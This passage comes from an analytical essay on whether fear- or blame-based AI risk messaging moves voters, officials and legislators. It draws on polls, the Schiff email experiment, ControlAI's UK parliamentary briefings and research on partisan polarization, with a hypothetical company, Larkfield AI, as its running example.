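| What success requires | Refusal of one permit | Every capable developer stopping |
| What supporters must believe | That the project will cost them something | A disputed forecast |

Any of these differences could explain why one campaign attracts more people than the other, even if nobody felt angry.

Some people seem to oppose local data centres as a way to object to unregulated AI. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, only 38% chose the ban. The rules covered security, transparency, extreme risks and retraining for workers. Support for the ban fell by 19 points even though the rules didn't address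 water, noise or electricity bills.

A campaign can therefore use a local dispute to attract people who are worried about AI in general. But if the town refuses Larkfield's application, the company may build elsewhere and train the same model, so the residents could win without slowing AI development or making any model safer.

Campaigners could test how much the message matters by varying it while keeping the local decision the same. Before the planning vote, they could send a random half of households a leaflet about the water the data centre would use, and the other half a leaflet about the dangerous models Larkfield plans to train there. Both leaflets would name the company and ask people to attend the same meeting. If the water leaflet brought in many more people, the weakness of extinction campaigns couldn't be explained only by the lack of a local decision to contest.

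### The November 2026 elections

Voters who were worried about AI had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% of registered voters in a spring NBC News poll thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, but that voters didn't trust either party to deal with the problems. Supporters of both parties also gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control. When voters agree on a goal but don't believe either party will achieve it, they have little reason to change their vote over it.

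President Trump was a clearer target than either party. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and that he had opposed slowing development because he feared China would gain an advantage. But Trump wasn't on the ballot in November, and some of that disapproval may reflect a general dislike of him.

AI may influence local votes about data centres more than races for Congress. A local ballot measure would let people vote on one proposal, while a vote for Congress also depends on the economy, the president and much else. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but voters who care a great deal about AI can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

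Election results alone can't show whether campaign messages about AI persuaded anyone. Campaign groups choose which candidates to support, so a group that mostly backed likely winners would have a good record even if its adverts had no effect. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without the adverts or, better still, households that a campaign had randomly assigned to receive them or not.

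## Lawmakers and officials

Emotions about AI can affect legislation in two ways. Elites, meaning the legislators, officials and staff who make or directly shape policy, may feel frightened or angry themselves, or they may stay calm but respond to voters who are. Suppose a senator reads the blame message about Larkfield AI, becomes furious and drafts a bill to fine the company. A calm colleague drafts an identical bill because 400 constituents have sent angry emails. One good briefing might have persuaded the furious senator, but only pressure from voters would have persuaded the colleague.

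### Does expertise protect officials from emotion?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary citizens and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the two groups reacted significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Officials might still react less than other people to alarming information, because they deal with it all the time. Elites sometimes hold different opinions from the public, but Kertzer's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of these differences to the kinds of people who become elites rather than to their expertise.

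These results don't prove that elites and citizens react alike. If an experiment changed nobody's mind, it can't show whether elites are harder to influence. Guntermann and Lenz therefore want more experiments that clearly have an effect, or that at least pass a manipulation check. Small samples also make differences hard to detect. Suppose a frightening message raises support for a policy by 0.3 standard deviations in an experiment on 1,000 citizens, and by 0.1 in the same experiment on 100 officials. The officials reacted only a third as strongly, but the margin of error on the 0.2 difference is about 0.4, so the researchers would report no significant difference.

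Jennifer Lerner, who developed the appraisal-tendency framework with Keltner, has studied anger in security experts. In December 2015, NPR's Shankar Vedantam described experiments in which she showed civilians pictures of Arabs celebrating the September 11 attacks. Military and national security experts saw a picture of an ISIS fighter standing beside the journalist James Foley just before Foley's murder. The pictures made both groups angry, and both then thought in simpler terms.

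Anger therefore seems to affect experts too, but this account can't show whether expertise weakens the effect, because the two groups saw different pictures and Vedantam gives no figures. If the experts were half as sensitive to anger but saw a picture that was twice as upsetting, the two groups would have reacted the same way.

A full report of the experiments would help but is hard to find. Lerner's *Selected Publications* lists papers up to 2024 but none on these experiments, though a selective list could leave one out. Lerner also had a grant to compare how anger affects leaders and the general population, but the main findings in the project report on Grantome, a grants database, are about stress, sadness and gratitude. In an undated paper for the National Academies, Lerner included how anger biases military decisions in a list of questions that researchers still needed to answer.

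Experts are prone to other biases. Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that they were badly overconfident, as members of the public often are. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training improved their judgements. The study did not measure emotion, but it is a reason not to assume that officials reason better than other people just because their jobs involve important judgements.

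A politician's situation may matter more than expertise. Expecting to justify a decision can weaken the influence of incidental emotion, but Lerner links this effect to an unbiased audience (interview in Scarantino's *How Cognition Became Hot*, 2016). Legislators often answer to party leaders and voters who have already made up their minds, so a senator who expects a furious public meeting about Larkfield has little reason to set anger aside.

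Lerner also found that leaders are less stressed than others in their organisations, apparently because they feel more in control. Fear is associated with a lack of control, so legislators might be less easily frightened than the public. But they have much less control over whether a foreign company trains a dangerous model than over whether roads get repaired.

### Stories and facts for state legislators

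In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story about AI, and others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control message gave only basic background about the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the emails were about economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones.

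All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy. The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on a story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar, or attended it. The stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control message, about as much as the expert information did. Social and ethical subjects worked as well as economic ones in both parties.

One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about competition between the US and China. The arrest story is closer to a blame message, but neither story warned of a catastrophe. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure what legislators felt, so the stories may have worked because they were easier to follow than a page of statistics.

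A 30% increase could be small in absolute terms. If 10% of the control group engaged, the stories would have raised that to 13%. With six groups of about 1,200 legislators each, the margin of error for comparing two messages would then be about 2.7 percentage points. One story could have been a fifth more engaging than another without the experiment detecting it, so the result is a poor guide to which kind of story works best.

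Clicking on a story about AI also doesn't mean that a legislator will vote to regulate it. A legislator who opposes new rules may attend a webinar to prepare for the debate, and aides may have made some of the clicks.

The experiment took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position on AI. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not passed a law on AI, which suggests the emails worked partly because the subject was new. Legislators who have since attended several debates on AI may be less curious. Engagement was also much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, so emails like these may mostly reach people who already have help understanding the subject.

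### Briefing British parliamentarians on extinction

ControlAI's briefings in the UK are more relevant to catastrophe messages, because the group talked to lawmakers about extinction and asked them for a public commitment. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) describes 140 introductory meetings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these meetings, and only their staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the people briefed were members of the House of Commons, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

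An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), explains what ControlAI told parliamentarians. García Martínez showed them a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with its signatories, who included leading AI scientists and the heads of AI labs. The briefings relied on this statement because a stranger from a campaign group who simply asserted that AI could cause extinction would have had to prove it. Some parliamentarians were surprised, or even uncomfortable, that people building the technology had signed. García Martínez then explained that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and argued that AI should have to meet safety standards, as bridges, medicines and aircraft do. The evidence also included press articles and a YouGov poll in which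 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

The message was mainly about catastrophe and precautions to prevent it, although it sometimes included blame. When parliamentarians suggested that the heads of AI labs were exaggerating the danger to attract investment, García Martínez mentioned safety staff who had resigned from OpenAI after losing trust in the company.

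ControlAI asked parliamentarians to publicly support its own statement, which repeats the warning about extinction, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not ask for a pause or a ban. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported the statement. By February 2026, the statement had more than 100 supporters, but some became involved through colleagues, so dividing the number of supporters by the number of briefings would not give a success rate.

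ControlAI later argued more directly for a ban on superintelligence. In December 2025, some MPs called for one, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. These speeches are better evidence of support for a halt than the signatures are, but they came from a smaller group.

#### Why the signatures don't show that fear worked

ControlAI had no control group and didn't measure fear. The parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting may also have been unusually sympathetic. For example, a parliament of 1,000 members might include 100 who would sign the statement as soon as anyone asked. If 50 of them and 100 of the other members accepted a meeting, 50 of the 150 people ControlAI briefed would sign, or one in three, even if the briefing changed no one's mind.

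The briefings probably changed some minds, but not necessarily through fear. Around 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in the earlier post were only somewhat familiar with AI, so many of them were learning basic facts. They may have been impressed by the famous names on the 2023 statement, or have seen that regulation was popular. García Martínez also mentions a scandal over sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate. An advocate writing about a successful campaign also naturally says more about the people it persuaded.

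The account is still good evidence for the narrower claim that some parliamentarians will sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Before the campaign, several MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would. More than 100 parliamentarians from across the political spectrum then signed one, which disproves that prediction even without a control group.

On hearing about a problem this large, one parliamentarian in the meetings interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Another was defeatist, pointing out that governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides removed from the internet. Both reactions fit Witte's argument that a threat needs a credible response. García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier in the conversation. For a parliamentarian, these can be as simple as asking a minister a question, which is much easier than pausing AI development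 and may make the subject feel less hopeless.

ControlAI could have tested the briefings by randomly assigning people to meetings in either March or June, then comparing how many in each group had signed by the end of May. With 70 people in each group, a difference between 10% and 33% would be well outside the margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But groups of that size would be too small to compare a briefing about catastrophe with one about blame, because a difference between 33% and 43% could easily be due to chance.

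### How local officials' views changed

Surveys can show whether officials became more worried about AI and more supportive of regulation at the same time, but they can't isolate the effect of a message. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022. They put the same questions to 504 officials a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

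| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same view, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Same view, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Pessimism rose by 20 percentage points and support for regulation by 18, both much more than the margin of error of about six points. Worry may have increased support for regulation, as the polls of the public suggest it could. But officials also had a year to try ChatGPT, read about it and hear from voters. Hatz and colleagues didn't measure fear or anger, and they acknowledge that events other than ChatGPT's release may have contributed.

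Officials mostly expected familiar harms. In the two surveys combined, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. When asked about the chance of a war between great powers, 24% said they didn't know. Only 30% felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, so even a message that just explained the technology might have influenced many of them.

Among these officials, the gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 points to 16. This may be partly because Democrats' support was already high and had less room to rise. The narrowing is also less certain than the overall rise in support. If about 200 members of each party answered each survey, the 16-point change would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

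The two parties had similar expectations of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over policy. Democrats were more likely to favour higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust laws and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. A catastrophe message that made Republican officials as worried as Democratic ones might therefore not make them want the same laws. These were local officials in 2023, and most didn't expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress who face a bill on AI also have to consider their party leaders and the next election.

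### Pressure from voters

Voters' emotions can influence a legislator who doesn't share them. *Terrified or Enraged?* describes an experiment that varied both the news people saw about terrorist attacks and the emotion they were encouraged to feel. Anger increased their support for retaliation. The paper argues that this anger limits what elected leaders can do, because they need angry people's votes. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what leaders did.

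Leaders can respond only to what they think voters want, and they are often wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If legislators similarly underestimate how much voters care about AI, a campaign may achieve more by showing them a poll than by making voters angrier. If they overestimate it, an accurate poll could weaken the campaign.

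Emails and phone calls are more visible to legislators but less representative of public opinion. Suppose 150 of a district's 75,000 voters write about AI in a month, and a blame message about Larkfield doubles that to 300. The legislator's office will notice, even though only 0.4% of voters have written. Blame messages could therefore influence a legislator without changing average opinion, especially since angry political posts tend to spread further than others.

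ControlAI's campaign offers some evidence that this kind of pressure works. García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and support then grew steadily until there were 40 or 50. After that it grew faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents used ControlAI's online tool to email their MPs. Both increased at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. A campaign could test the emails by asking its members to write to a random half of undecided MPs one month and the other half the next.

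A surge of public attention seems to affect the number of bills legislators propose sooner than the number they pass. According to Hatz and colleagues, the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but only 14 became law. A legislator can propose a bill with little effort and show voters that somebody is acting, but passing it requires a majority and gives opponents time to organise.

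AI companies can apply pressure too. García Martínez cites another advocate's count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 US elections. A legislator who receives 300 angry emails about Larkfield may therefore also have to worry about a well-funded opponent at the next election, although these figures don't show how many votes the money changed.

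### Would blame divide the parties?

Once an issue divides the parties, public anger may influence only one of them. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why early AI laws in US states often had support from both parties, and why that cooperation later became harder. It identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan. The table applies them to Larkfield, using some examples from the paper and some invented ones.

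| What can divide the parties | Less divisive | More divisive |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | A model escaped from a test | A big corporation put profit before the public |
| The proposed policy | A working group to study AI | A new tax on AI companies |
| Who campaigns for it | University researchers | Civil rights groups or technology executives |
| The area of policy it belongs to | Planning for natural disasters | Consumer protection |

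A blame message could easily fall into the right-hand column on every row. It accuses a corporation, invites punishment, appeals to groups that already campaign against big business, and treats AI as a consumer protection issue, which earlier research found to divide the parties at state level. A catastrophe message about a model that nobody can contain is less tied to old political arguments. But it could also divide the parties if it called for a pause, because a pause is a much stronger measure than a working group.

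Jacobson and colleagues didn't test blame messages, so this argument extends their theory. Their survey, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, also drew responses from only 129 state legislators in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Their case studies, from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, covered only regulations that had passed. Bills that split the parties are more likely to fail, so looking only at successful ones makes early lawmaking seem more cooperative than it was.

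Jacobson and colleagues' account of growing division and the finding of a narrowing gap among local officials could both be correct. Republican officials could have become more favourable to regulation in general while the parties grew further apart over particular bills. A question about whether the government should regulate AI doesn't mention fines, taxes or who would enforce the rules. Jacobson and colleagues argue that vague early agreement turned into disputes as legislators considered stronger measures and lobbyists became better organised.

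There is a good reply to the worry about blame, which is that people in both parties already distrust technology companies. In the May 2026 CBS poll, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats thought that AI companies were promoting AI to gain power. State legislators from both parties were also equally interested in emails about AI's social harms. In the UK, García Martínez noticed few differences between parties and found that personal background mattered more, such as having studied computer science or having a child who works in technology. (Those meetings were mostly about catastrophe, though, so they say little about how Conservative and Labour politicians would react to an attack on a company.)

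The reply is more convincing about the problem than the solution. Republicans and Democrats could be equally angry at Larkfield's managers and still disagree about whether to tax the company, break it up or let its victims sue. Stronger antitrust laws had the support of 58% of local officials, but support was higher among Democrats. The parties would have less to disagree about if a blame message asked only for independent tests before release.

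Whom a message blames probably also matters. Neither party has much reason to defend managers who switched off two safeguards to save time. But Republican legislators who endorsed a message blaming President Trump for failing to regulate Larkfield would be criticising their own leader.
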